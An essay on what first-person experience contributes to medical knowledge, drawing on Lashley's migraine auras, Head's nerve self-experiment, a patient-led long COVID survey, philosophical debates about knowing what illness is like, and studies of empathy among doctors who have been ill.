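Aristides Leão, a doctoral student at Harvard, found a similar speed in rabbits. When he stimulated the surface of the brain, a drop in electrical activity spread slowly to neighbouring areas. This was the cortical spreading depression that Haghdoost had read about. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that it moved at about 3 millimetres a minute and that Leão did not know of Lashley's paper. Leão published his discovery in 1944 and suspected a connection with migraine, but Peter Milner connected it with Lashley's blind spots only in 1958, in a brief note.

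Hadjikhani, Sanchez del Rio and colleagues looked for the same process in people in *Mechanisms of migraine aura revealed by functional MRI in human visual cortex* (2001). They scanned three men during five auras. One man could often bring on an attack by playing basketball for about 80 minutes, so they could start scanning him before his aura began. The other two worked in the same building as the scanner and could be scanned within 20 minutes of their first symptoms. The scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen in the visual cortex while the men viewed a flickering checkerboard.

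The basketball player squeezed a bulb when his aura started. Until then, his cortex had responded normally to the checkerboard. The signal then rose for about three minutes and fell, and the response to the checkerboard weakened. This change spread along the cortex at 3.5 ± 1.1 millimetres a minute, from the areas for central vision towards those for peripheral vision, which was consistent with his drawing of the aura. On another day, playing basketball did not bring on an attack, and the scan showed nothing unusual.

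The scans also showed that the change in the basketball player began in a neighbouring visual area called V3A and reached the striate cortex only later. Lashley could not have learned this from observing and drawing his auras, because more than one area contains a map of the visual field.

*Mapping the migraine* (McLeod, Josephson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first direct recording of the wave during a human migraine. The patient, a 32-year-old woman, had electrodes in her brain to prepare for possible epilepsy surgery when a migraine began. Electrical activity fell at the back of her left hemisphere, and the fall moved forwards at 3 millimetres a minute. Meanwhile, she had a shimmering blind spot in the upper right of her visual field, where a disturbance in the left hemisphere should appear.

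Some researchers had doubted that Leão's wave caused aura. *Cortical spreading depression in migraine* includes the objection that surgeons had failed to produce the wave in the exposed brains of 23 patients. The 2025 recording makes this doubt harder to maintain, and Medvedeva, Smirnova and Vinogradova (2026), in *Heightened Sensitivity of the Hyperexcitable Occipital Cortex to Spreading Depression*, treat the wave as the recognised basis of aura. Even the doubters agreed that some slow process travels across the cortex during an aura. Lashley's drawings were evidence for such a process but did not show what it was.

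Lashley knew from his own experience that his blind spot lasted 20 minutes, as the woman with her eyes shut knows that her legs are crossed. Nobody else could have found this out in the same way, but once he published it, it became ordinary evidence. Everyone who read his paper then knew the same fact from a different source.

### A neurologist who cut his own nerves

Henry Head, a London neurologist, wanted to know how feeling returns after a nerve injury. His hospital patients could reliably say whether they felt a touch, but they could tell him little about what it felt like. They also wanted to get better rather than sit through long experiments. W. H. R. Rivers, a Cambridge researcher who advised him on psychology, thought introspection was useful only when done by a trained observer, so Head became the subject himself. The two men published the results in 1908 and reprinted them, with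 colleagues, in *Studies in Neurology* (1920).

On 25 April 1903 a surgeon cut two nerves in Head's left arm and stitched the ends back together. The next morning, Head could not feel cotton wool, a pinprick, heat or cold on part of the back of his hand. But he noticed at once when someone pressed the area with a finger or pencil, and he could tell where. The surgeon said that if he had not known about the operation, he would have thought Head's sense of touch was intact. In a narrow strip along one border of the numb area, a painful stimulus felt more unpleasant than on normal skin.

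Head concluded that there were two kinds of sensibility, which depended on different nerves. The cruder kind, which he called "protopathic", covered pain and extremes of heat and cold. The finer kind, "epicritic", covered light touch and small differences in temperature. But the surgeons Wilfred Trotter and H. M. Davies cut several of their own nerves and got different results. *A Lesson in Self-Experimentation* (1913), another article in The Hospital, reports that they found all forms of sensation tended to return together, and that the same nerve could apparently serve both functions. Head's theory nevertheless dominated the subject until about 1940.

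All three men were medically trained and had felt sensation return to their own skin, so neither side could settle the dispute by appealing to first-person experience. Head was the only subject of an experiment on a question he had already spent two years studying, and his expectations may have influenced how he sorted his sensations. Rivers had good reason to want a trained observer, but training also gives an observer theories to confirm.

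Head also took a bigger risk in inferring two systems of nerves from two groups of sensations than Lashley did in inferring a speed from the position of a blind spot. Lashley had only to judge where the blind spot was and read a clock, whereas Head had to decide which sensations belonged together, the sort of general judgement about experience that Schwitzgebel thinks people are bad at. Head's experiment was still useful. Rheinländer and Weih (2023), in *Henry Head (1861–1940) und seine Bedeutung für die Neurologie*, credit it with helping generations of neurologists understand nerve injuries and predict recovery.

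### Whether a brain scan could check a report of pain

Brain scans may not settle such disputes, because researchers interpret them using other people's reports. If a patient says he is in agony but his scan lacks a pattern found in other people who report pain, researchers may suspect that he is mistaken or lying. But if the other people's reports were systematically wrong, a judgment based on the scan would repeat the error.

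Alvin Goldman used the term "problem of calibration" for the question of how reliable introspection is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that researchers have to use introspection itself to answer it, by checking whether its results fit with each other and with other evidence. There is no consensus on how much weight each check should have.

If pain is just a way of feeling, a scanner that contradicted everyone's sincere reports would be a bad measure of pain. Thermometers, by contrast, can correct our sensations. People could first check them roughly against what felt hot and cold, and now they trust a thermometer more than their fingers. This is possible because heat is distinct from the sensation of heat, as Kripke pointed out, so an instrument can track heat better than the sensation does.

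The case of the woman with electrodes in her brain shows how much doctors can depend on what a patient tells them. In the American Headache Society's *Intracranial Recording Reveals New Insight into Migraine Aura*, McLeod says that the patient's flat brain waves worried the team, and they sent her for a CT scan, which was clear. They realised that they had recorded a migraine only later that day, after going through her history with her.

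The calibration problem is less serious for Lashley's blind spot. Hadjikhani and colleagues made their maps by showing patterns at known places in the visual field and recording which parts of the cortex responded, so the maps did not depend on anyone's description of an aura. The wave could therefore have followed a different path from the one in the basketball player's drawing, and the match is evidence that his drawing was accurate. Researchers can use such maps to check where and when an experience seems to occur, but they have no similar map for how much something hurts.

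Fatigue raises the same difficulty. In *Are you weary of illness?*, Missel, Witting and Beck (2026) start from Missel's own experience of myasthenia gravis, a disease in which antibodies disrupt the signals from nerves to muscles. They distinguish fatigability, a drop in performance that researchers can measure, from the fatigue a patient feels. A patient may perform well in a muscle test and still be exhausted. Missel also describes an "illness weariness" that differs from physical tiredness. She got the word from her neurologist. Other patients can tell her whether they recognise the feeling. This is the kind of check Goldman had in mind, but a weak one, because they may be adopting a description they have just read.

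Spener proposed in 2024 that researchers stop looking for one verdict on introspection and instead consider case by case whether a study relies on attention, passive awareness or recollection, and how it is set up. This does not solve Goldman's problem in general, but it is good practical advice. The man with the bulb only had to signal a change as it happened. Lashley had to watch his blind spot and draw it, which takes more skill but relies less on memory. The observer does not have to be a scientist. *Features of 1,000 episodes of migraine aura over 18 years* (2013) describes a man who drew more than 1,000 of his auras, marking their progress at one-minute intervals, so that researchers could digitise and analyse the drawings. A questionnaire about the past six months relies on recollection and needs other safeguards.

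### A survey by people with long COVID

In the first months of the pandemic, most research on COVID-19 concerned severely ill people. Many people with milder or undiagnosed infections did not recover as expected and found each other online. In *NeuroCOVID-19*, Guedes (2022) traces the term "long COVID" to a tweet in May 2020 by Elisa Perego, an Italian archaeologist. Doctors who were ill themselves soon joined the campaign for recognition of the condition.

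The Patient-Led Research Collaborative, a group of researchers with long COVID, designed an online survey, and Davis and colleagues published the results in 2021. The survey covered 203 symptoms in 3,762 people from 56 countries who had been ill for more than 28 days. According to Guedes, 85 per cent of respondents reported cognitive dysfunction, 77 per cent headache and 88 per cent mood disorders.

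These rates are much higher than those in some other studies. Guedes cites one that followed 1,733 patients with confirmed COVID-19, in which 2 per cent had headaches and 23 per cent had anxiety or depression. He attributes the survey's high rates partly to selection, because it reached people through patient support groups. People who recovered in a fortnight had little reason to join such a group, and the survey did not cover illnesses that short. Its figures therefore describe people with long illnesses who were looking for support, and cannot be used to estimate how often an infection leads to long COVID. Only 1,020 respondents had a positive test, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had never been infected, some of whom would also have had headaches and low mood.

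Each researcher could feel her own symptoms, but could not tell from them how common those symptoms were among patients. The researchers' experience was more useful for deciding what to study. They knew that the illness existed when few studies were looking for it, and they probably knew to ask about symptoms that a hospital questionnaire would have left out.

The patients' view of what kind of illness long COVID is has had mixed success. Many rejected the names "post-COVID" and "chronic COVID", partly because their symptoms seemed to continue directly from the original infection. Guedes reports that, in current medical opinion, doctors must rule out an acute infection before they diagnose long COVID, which separates the two conditions more sharply than the campaigners wanted. An illness can feel continuous even if its cause changes, just as Piot's two pneumonias were different problems that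 followed one infection.

### Reports as data about what people believe

Dennett thinks a survey like this collects people's beliefs about their experience. Gallagher's *Fantasies and Facts* quotes Dennett's description of a first-person science of consciousness as "a discipline with no methods, no data, no results, no future, no promise". Dennett instead proposes heterophenomenology, the study of other people's experience from outside. Researchers record what a person says and interpret it as an account of how things seem to her. They accept as data that she believes she has a certain experience, but not yet that she has it. Then they look for the best explanation of her belief, also using her behaviour and measurements of her body. Her belief may turn out to be correct or mistaken.

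Lashley's calculation still holds if we treat his report only as evidence that he believed the blind spot took 20 minutes to cross his visual field. He drew it as it moved, and other people's measurements agree with his, so the best explanation of his belief is that it did take about 20 minutes. Davis and colleagues' results need even less adjustment, because a survey already consists of what people report.

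Gallagher objects that researchers cannot interpret a report without relying on first-person experience. To understand what a patient means by "pain", they must either think of their own pains or use everyday categories that ultimately come from other people's experience, neither of which they have checked scientifically. Gallagher prefers methods that treat experience as a subject of study in its own right. In Francisco Varela's neurophenomenology, for example, researchers train people to develop their own categories for describing an experience, then use those categories to analyse the measurements.

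The objection matters more for some reports than for others. A scientist blind from birth could calculate the speed of Lashley's wave from the coordinates of his drawings. A scientist born unable to feel pain could collect pain ratings, find that a drug lowers them, and publish a sound paper recommending it. Neither would need to have had a similar experience. Dennett can say that their results would be as good as anyone else's. Gallagher can answer that the second scientist would not fully understand what the drug relieved. Both seem right, which suggests that a scientist can have all the data the science needs about an experience without knowing what the experience is like.

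Published observations preserve the structure of an experience particularly well. A reader can learn that a blind spot was crescent-shaped, began near the centre of vision and lasted 20 minutes. Ratings can also record that one pain was worse than another. But even with precise ratings, it is much less clear that a reader who has never had a pain learns how any of them felt. Jackson in 1982 would have said that such a paper leaves out a fact, while Lewis would have said that it leaves out no information but fails to give the reader certain abilities. The success of Lashley's method does not decide between these views, because his calculation used only the position and timing of the blind spot.

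Airy knew someone who had such terrible attacks that they shuddered at the name and turned away from a drawing of the aura. Medical students have been looking at Airy's drawings for more than 150 years, and most of them have presumably learned what the aura looks like without feeling that dread.

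## Whether people who have not been ill can come to know what it is like

People learn most things by hearing or reading about them. If Sarah knows that a play starts at eight and tells Sam, Sam normally knows it too. Airy's drawings have similarly taught generations of medical students the shape of a migraine aura. If words could also convey what a migraine is like, a researcher would not have to fall ill to find out.

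### The experience condition

Many people think that words cannot teach someone who has not been ill what it is like. Cath calls their view the experience condition, which says that a person knows what it is like to do or undergo something only if she has done or undergone it herself. Lewis came close to this view when he wrote about Vegemite, though he allowed for artificial ways of learning the taste. The philosopher L. A. Paul holds that stories, testimony and theories cannot teach anyone what a truly new type of experience is like.

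Yet people who have had an experience often write about it for people who have not. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, cites Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran who wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people thinking of enlisting and for the politicians who might send them to fight. Cath also mentions Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has interviewed hundreds of veterans but has never been to war. It would be odd to say that she has learned nothing about what war is like. Haghdoost seems to take both sides in a single article, saying that no reading could have prepared him for a migraine and then describing one for his readers.

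One reply is that such books teach something other than what war is like, such as facts about war. L. A. Paul seems to favour this view in a footnote, but she finds it hard to say what the books do teach. Cath doubts that this view can explain why people try so hard to tell each other what things are like, or why they can have a moral obligation to understand lives unlike their own.

Cath's own answer starts from a puzzle about other kinds of knowledge. Miguel points at a passing cyclist and tells a friend that *that* is a way for her to ride a bicycle. She now knows a true answer to the question of how to ride, but in most conversations nobody would say she knows how to ride. Jackson's Mary is in a similar position when she watches someone look at a tomato and thinks that red looks *that* way. She has a true answer but seems to hold it in the wrong way. Cath concludes that people normally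 say someone knows what an experience is like only if she has an answer and holds it in a "phenomenal way", which draws on her own feelings. A speaker can tell her the answer but cannot give her this way of holding it.

### Knowing in part

Cath also argues that such knowledge comes in degrees, as other answers to questions do. Someone who knows some of the reasons why the Roman Empire fell knows in part why it fell. Similarly, a woman who has just received a cancer diagnosis may know only in part what it is like to live with cancer, while a man who has been through years of treatment knows it much better. Cath distinguishes three grades, which apply to migraine as follows:

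- **Gold:** a person knows a way that migraine feels, and her idea of the feeling comes from attending to her own migraine.
- **Silver:** her idea comes from attending to similar experiences of her own, such as ordinary headaches and bright light after a sleepless night.
- **Bronze:** she knows truths about how migraine feels but draws on no relevant experience.

Words can convey bronze knowledge directly. They can also help a person towards silver knowledge by telling her which of her own experiences to use and how to change them. Amy Kind calls this imaginative scaffolding. A reader who has had ordinary headaches can build on them by following Haghdoost's account. Cath gives the example of an ambulance officer who reads about war and draws on her memories of treating people with terrible injuries.

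Bronze knowledge is the weakest part of this answer. Most people would deny that a scientist born unable to feel pain knows what a migraine is like, however much he has read. Cath can agree that they would usually be right, so his claim that the scientist partly knows depends on a less common use of "knows what it is like". The case for silver knowledge is stronger, because the reader with headaches seems to have a better idea of what a migraine is like than the scientist does, even though neither has had one.

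Silver knowledge has limits too. If some experiences are so simple that they share no parts with any others, nobody could imagine them by combining parts of other experiences. Cath suggests that the experience condition may be true of these in normal circumstances. Seeing red is a candidate, though Kind points out that apparently simple experiences may be complex. An illness is complex, since it combines pains, moods, fears and disrupted plans, and most adults have had versions of many of these.

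A reader also has no way to check the imagined migraine against a real one. Readers could easily misunderstand the experience Carel describes in *Suffering, critical illness, and radical bodily doubt* (Carel, 2025). She uses "bodily doubt" for losing the confidence people normally have that their legs will carry them and their lungs will work. A healthy reader might think of slipping in the street or feeling too exhausted for a party. Carel warns that bodily doubt differs from these because it can begin at any moment and replaces the familiar world with an uncanny one. Her warning gives healthy readers a better idea of bodily doubt, although someone who had never been afraid would probably get little from it.

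Having had an experience does not guarantee a good grasp of it either. A person with severe aphantasia, who cannot form mental images, may be less able to imagine a room she has often visited than someone who has only seen a photograph of it. Practice also improves a person's grasp of an experience. In a thought experiment by Lee, Ms Scarlet spends five minutes a day looking at 100 labelled shades of red and then tries to identify them without the labels. She does badly at first and gradually improves. A patient who has had one migraine may have trouble telling the start of the next from tiredness, while a patient who has had hundreds recognises it at once. Cath therefore treats his three grades as a rough guide to how well people can imagine and recognise an experience.

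### Illness as a transformative experience

L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative, meaning that they teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also change what she cares about. Her main example is becoming a parent. Someone deciding whether to have a child does not know what parenthood will be like for her, or how much she will value it once it has changed her. Paul concludes that such a person cannot decide rationally in the usual way, by comparing how much she would value each outcome.

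Carel, Kidd and Pettigrew (2016), in *Illness as transformative experience*, extend the idea to serious illness, which people rarely choose. They argue that illness teaches a person what it is like to receive a diagnosis, to live with new symptoms or to face death soon. It may also change her ambitions, friendships or religious beliefs in ways nobody can predict. They cite Robert Klitzman's book *When Doctors Become Patients*, in which doctors say that nothing in their careers prepared them, as evidence that she could not have learned this otherwise.

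*Trading places*, published in AAMCNews by the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes how Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, became depressed after his sister died in the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. His whole body ached and he could not get out of bed. He thought he had some kind of flu, and he took three months to accept that he was depressed. He said he had not appreciated what his patients went through. The episode supports his view that he learned something from being ill, but it also shows how little he learned from the experience alone, since he had the aches for weeks without knowing that they were symptoms of grief.

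Other doctors learned things that a patient could easily have told them. Rana Awdish, a critical care physician, was bleeding to death when she heard a doctor say, "She's trying to die on us." She had used similar language without thinking about how it sounded to a patient. Anyone can state that such words frighten people, even if she needed the experience to take that fact seriously.

Not all doctors find illness such a surprise. For *Understanding the User's Point of View* (2023), Massa, Lai and colleagues interviewed 29 doctors with cancer and 30 patients with comparable education and jobs outside medicine, at a hospital in Cagliari, Italy. Many of the doctors said they had felt prepared, mainly because they knew the stages of treatment and their likely prognosis. For one doctor who had cared for dying patients, such knowledge made things worse, because it led to visions of catastrophe.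 The interviewer took notes instead of recording the interviews, so the details deserve some caution, but the study usefully balances a book in which many doctors felt unprepared.

Even so, some of the doctors had been better prepared for the course of the disease than for living through it, and they changed their minds about particular symptoms. They had regarded weakness, altered taste and mild constipation as minor because they were not life-threatening. After having cancer, they realised how much such symptoms spoil a patient's days and began to treat them earlier.

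Carel and colleagues say that people who have not been ill can find reading about illness informative and can learn a great deal by caring for an ill person. In their view, only knowing "fully and first-hand" requires the experience, and they remark that L. A. Paul sets a rather high standard for knowledge. This claim is compatible with Cath's, because a person can lack full knowledge and still know a good deal.

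### What healthy people get wrong

Carel and colleagues also cite research in health psychology and economics showing that when healthy people imagine life with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer, they rate it lower than people who have the condition do. Sighted people think blindness is worse than blind people do. Patients' well-being drops substantially around the time of diagnosis, then returns within a year or two to slightly below its earlier level.

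The healthy people may be imagining the first weeks of an illness, when a patient thinks about it constantly, instead of an ordinary day three years later. The two groups may also use the scale differently. A patient who rates her life at seven out of ten may be comparing herself with other patients, or with her own worst month, in which case some of the gap between their ratings comes from different standards and not from how life feels. The averages also leave out people who are too ill to fill in a questionnaire.

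If the finding is right, healthy people misjudge what illness is like, but data can correct the mistake. Someone who learns that most people adapt to blindness has learned something about what it is like to be blind. Carel and colleagues recommend telling patients about adaptation when they are choosing a treatment, although patients may not believe it when they are diagnosed. L. A. Paul could reply that an average doesn't establish what the condition would be like for a particular patient. That is true, but it does show that some outcomes are more likely than others, and without it a patient who expects only misery would be deciding on a false belief.

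People also underestimate some conditions. Haghdoost found migraine worse than he had supposed. He was judging an attack, whereas survey respondents were judging life with a condition, and a person can easily underestimate how bad an hour of pain is while overestimating how much the condition will spoil the next ten years.

### Learning an illness by living with it

L. A. Paul also imagines someone who becomes a vampire through a single bite and so learns what it is like. Victoria Paul (2025), in *Chronic illness as transformative activity*, doubts that this is a good model for chronic illness. She relies on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who distinguishes transformations that happen to a person from those she brings about by what she does. The would-be vampire learns nothing by offering her neck. In what Callard calls a transformative activity, a person learns by doing, and she keeps learning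 and changing only as long as she keeps doing it.

Victoria Paul thinks people often come to live with chronic illness in this second way. A patient finds out which medicine suits her and decides how to fit the illness into her days, without a clear idea of how these decisions will change her. Callard calls the reasons for such decisions proleptic, meaning a person acts on them before she fully has the values that would justify them. A patient might rearrange her working week for the sake of a good life with her illness, although she can't yet imagine such a life.

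Victoria Paul does not reject the account by Carel and colleagues. An illness may begin as a sudden disruption and later become an activity, or the patient may ignore it and undergo the changes. In *Pathology as a phenomenological tool* (Carel, 2021), Carel had also allowed for slow change. A stroke disrupts a person's life suddenly, she wrote, but a progressive disease may advance gradually until the patient no longer notices how far her world has shrunk. A "short walk" no longer means to her what it means to her friends.

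Adaptation may not depend on the patient's own efforts. Victoria Paul reports that anxiety and depression after a cancer diagnosis usually subside within the first year and takes this as evidence that people can adapt. But some patients may get used to their situation without trying, as people get used to a noisy street. To find out whether effort matters, researchers would have to compare patients who change their routines with similar patients who do not.

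Still, if she is even partly right, a researcher who develops a chronic disease does not learn what it is like on the first day. Within a minute of hearing her cancer diagnosis, Kimberly Allison knew what it was like to receive one, but nobody could learn in a minute what it is like to have chemotherapy for months. Some of what patients learn gradually is practical, such as how much they can do on a good day without feeling worse the next. People can often teach one another such skills, though the learner usually has to practise.

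### Reading another patient's feelings

Even fully knowing one's own illness does not tell a person what anyone else's is like. After his migraine attack, Haghdoost knew how his own head had felt, but to know how a patient's head feels he has to rely on what she tells him or assume that her migraine is like his. Most people expect that having been through something makes them better at judging how it feels to others. Psychologists have tested this by measuring empathic accuracy, which is how closely one person's judgement of another's thoughts or feelings matches what the other person reports.

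Hodges and colleagues (2010) tested whether having had an experience helps people understand others going through it. They studied 60 women: 20 who had never been mothers, 20 who were pregnant with their first child and 20 who had just given birth to their first. The women watched and responded to videotapes of 20 other new mothers. Those whose experience was closer to the mothers' felt more concern for them, and the mothers felt better understood when they saw these women's responses. But the women with closer experience were no more accurate about what the mothers had been thinking and feeling, and the new mothers among them projected their own experiences onto the women in the videos. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) point out in *Different faces of empathy* that with only 20 women in each group, the study could have missed a modest advantage in accuracy.

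Israelashvili and colleagues found that people judged another person's emotions less accurately when the event she described was more familiar to them, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In four studies with 803 people in total, participants watched videos of young women describing upsetting events, such as a fight with a parent or a parent's illness. They rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions and how familiar the event was to them. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the emotion ratings with the woman's own. Pooled across all four studies, the standardised association between familiarity and accuracy was −0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.49 to −0.26). In the last two studies, 76.8 and 81.4 per cent of participants thought that a similar experience would make people more accurate.

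One explanation is that the videos upset people who had been through something similar, and their distress distracted them. The fourth study partly supported this, since participants with similar experience reported more distress, which went with lower accuracy. The second study also provided some experimental evidence that people's own feelings get in the way. Half the participants had to rate how they themselves would feel before they rated the speaker, and their errors were about 7 per cent larger than the other half's.

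The main result is only a correlation, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to have had a sick parent. Participants who readily say that an event is familiar may differ in other ways, including how they use rating scales. Each study also relied on just three or four speakers, none of whom was describing her own physical illness. The studies therefore do not establish that having had migraine makes a doctor worse at understanding migraine patients, but they do count against the confident belief that it makes her better. The magazine Mindful reports a similar result from a study by Kang, in which people who shared an experience with a speaker read the speaker's emotions less well and remembered fewer details of the story correctly.

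General knowledge can help where experience does not. In *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, 161 people tried to infer the thoughts of new mothers. Their guesses were more accurate when they fitted the common stereotype of a new mother, especially when the mother's actual thought was typical. People can learn that stereotype without having a baby. Similarly, a doctor who has read many patients' accounts of migraine will know what they usually worry about. This may be a better guide to the next patient than her own single attack, though it will mislead her about an unusual patient.

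### Sympathy after the event

Haghdoost said that his migraine deepened his empathy, and there is evidence that hardship can have this effect. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, review earlier studies in which, for example, people who had had acne felt more compassion for a teenager with acne than other people did. But in their own experiments, they found an exception when the sufferer does not cope.

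They first studied a polar plunge, an event at which people jump into icy water. They randomly assigned 54 participants to read about a man named Pat either before their own plunge or up to a week after it. Pat wanted to jump but could not stand the cold and left. Participants who had already plunged felt less compassion for him than those who had not (3.54 against 4.60 on a seven-point scale) and more contempt (2.98 against 1.90).

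Perhaps the plunge had taught them that the water was not so bad. To test this, the researchers asked 135 students to judge an employee who had become too tired to finish a 20-minute test of memorising nine-digit strings. Students who had just taken the same test and were still tired rated his competence at 54 out of 100. Those who had never taken it gave him 47, and those who had taken it a week earlier gave him 42. The first and last groups had the same information about how hard the test was, so that cannot explain why their ratings differed.

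In a third study, of 227 Americans, people who had once been unemployed felt less compassion for a jobless man who turned to selling drugs than people who had always had work did. People who were currently unemployed felt the most. Those who had found work again also thought unemployment was easier to overcome, which partly explained their harshness. But they were not simply unsympathetic, since in a fourth study people with past experience had a more favourable view of someone who coped than others did.

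Ruttan and colleagues attribute this to the hot-cold empathy gap. People who are no longer in pain or exhausted can remember that it was bad, but they cannot bring the feeling back, so they underestimate its power. They also know that they got through it. Carel similarly says that people forget both the details and the quality of what they suffered in illness. If so, the knowledge researchers gain by falling ill may be at its best while they are ill, when they are least able to use it.

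These were judgements of strangers in short written stories, and a doctor who sees a patient every month may be kinder. But *Previously endured distress reduces the quality of the compassion extended toward sufferers* (Livne‐Tarandach, Jazaieri and Rabelo, 2024) reports an effect in the same direction for distress at work. A doctor who has finished chemotherapy might be very good with a patient who is coping with it and impatient with one who wants to stop treatment.

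Doctors tend to say that illness improved them. Woolf, Cave and colleagues (2007), in *It gives you an understanding you can't get from any book*, interviewed doctors who said that illness, often a relative's, had made them more considerate. They also surveyed 2,062 newly qualified British doctors and about 640 students at a London medical school. Third-year students who had suffered a serious illness, injury or assault in the previous three years were more anxious than other students and scored about 0.31 of a standard deviation lower in examinations. New doctors who had ever been seriously ill were less likely to feel prepared for work. Among new doctors who had never been seriously ill, 61 per cent of those with an ill friend or relative felt prepared, against 54 per cent of the rest.

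In the study, 85.5 per cent of the new doctors had personal experience of illness, but this includes illness in friends and relatives. Only 5.9 per cent had been seriously ill themselves. The researchers surveyed each person once, so they could not tell whether illness lowered the students' marks, for instance by keeping them away from classes, or whether something else caused both the illness and the lower marks. Examinations and feelings of readiness are also poor measures of whether someone knows what an illness is like. The results do suggest that being ill has serious drawbacks as a way to train a doctor, and that watching a relative go through an illness may teach a good deal with fewer drawbacks.

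### How far one illness generalises

Cath's definitions require only that a person know *a* way that an experience feels. Haghdoost meets this requirement for migraine. He does not know from his own case that it feels that way to most people, and his attack was in some ways unusual.

How a disease feels also depends on who has it and when. In *Ailing Hearts and Troubled Minds* (Wistrand, 2020), three doctors with heart disease give very different accounts. Max Pinner, a lung specialist, recognised his angina at once, on a night train in the 1930s. He then spent years concealing it and feeling guilty, while the colleagues he consulted told him he knew what to do. Robert Seaver, who had a heart attack in 1982, found it hard to be a doctor and a patient at the same time, and some of his patients left because he had proved fallible. John Mulligan, who had surgery in 2015, was happy to be a patient.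 He knew what to expect medically but was "woefully ill-prepared" for the fear, and he complained that nobody asked how he was doing. Mulligan had an enlarged aorta and the other two had diseased coronary arteries, so some differences may come from the disease, but most seem to come from the men and the times they lived in.

Doctors are also unusual patients. Most of those in Cagliari said their profession had helped them get tests sooner, and some were treated in separate rooms or at quieter times. A doctor who judged cancer care by her own case would probably underestimate the waiting, which other patients describe as one of the difficult parts.

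A single case can still show that something is possible, for instance that a migraine can begin with a day of unexplained gloom. It can also show a doctor what to ask. Once Haghdoost knows how disabling the gloom was, he can ask his next patient about her mood before the attack, and her answer is evidence about her. To find out how common such a day is, he would need a survey like the one the researchers with long COVID ran.

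### Past patients as experts

Lisa Roth, a paediatric oncologist who specialises in lymphoma, developed it herself at 33. She told AAMCNews that her illness helps her guide patients through losing their hair and waiting for scan results, things she had not thought about as a doctor. She later founded a programme for patients aged 15 to 39, who she thought were falling between children's and adult services. Other doctors could have noticed this need but apparently had not. The doctors in Cagliari who began treating "minor" symptoms also changed their practice in ways that patients could feel.

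Patients may also reasonably want to talk to someone who has been through the same thing. The mothers in the study by Hodges and colleagues felt better understood by women with similar experience, which matters to a frightened person. A former patient can offer words for feelings that are hard to describe and is proof that some people recover.

Former patients may wrongly treat their own case as the rule. Michelle Sullivan, a family doctor, once had a frightening episode of rapid, irregular heartbeat and could not catch her breath. She told AAMCNews that when patients now say they can't catch their breath, she tells them they are going to be all right. This is kind, and no doubt often true, but her recovery is not evidence about a patient whose breathlessness has a different cause. One of the doctors in Cagliari said that having cancer had made her better at recognising which patients were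 truly suffering and which only appeared to be. Nobody tested her ability, and the work by Israelashvili and colleagues gives reason to doubt it. If she is wrong, some patients in pain will go without treatment because she is sure she would recognise real suffering.

Shared experience can also make the work harder to bear. Another doctor in the same study had trouble treating patients with the same cancer as hers, especially young women with children, because they brought back feelings she wanted to forget. She said she would avoid these patients if she could.

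The best reason to consult former patients is therefore what they notice and can describe. The case is strongest when there are many of them, because comparing their accounts shows which parts of an illness are common and which are particular to one person. They have much less claim to overrule a current patient about how she feels. A doctor who has never had a headache, but who asks a patient about her migraine and believes her answer, may know more about it than a colleague who gets migraines and assumes the patient's must be the same.
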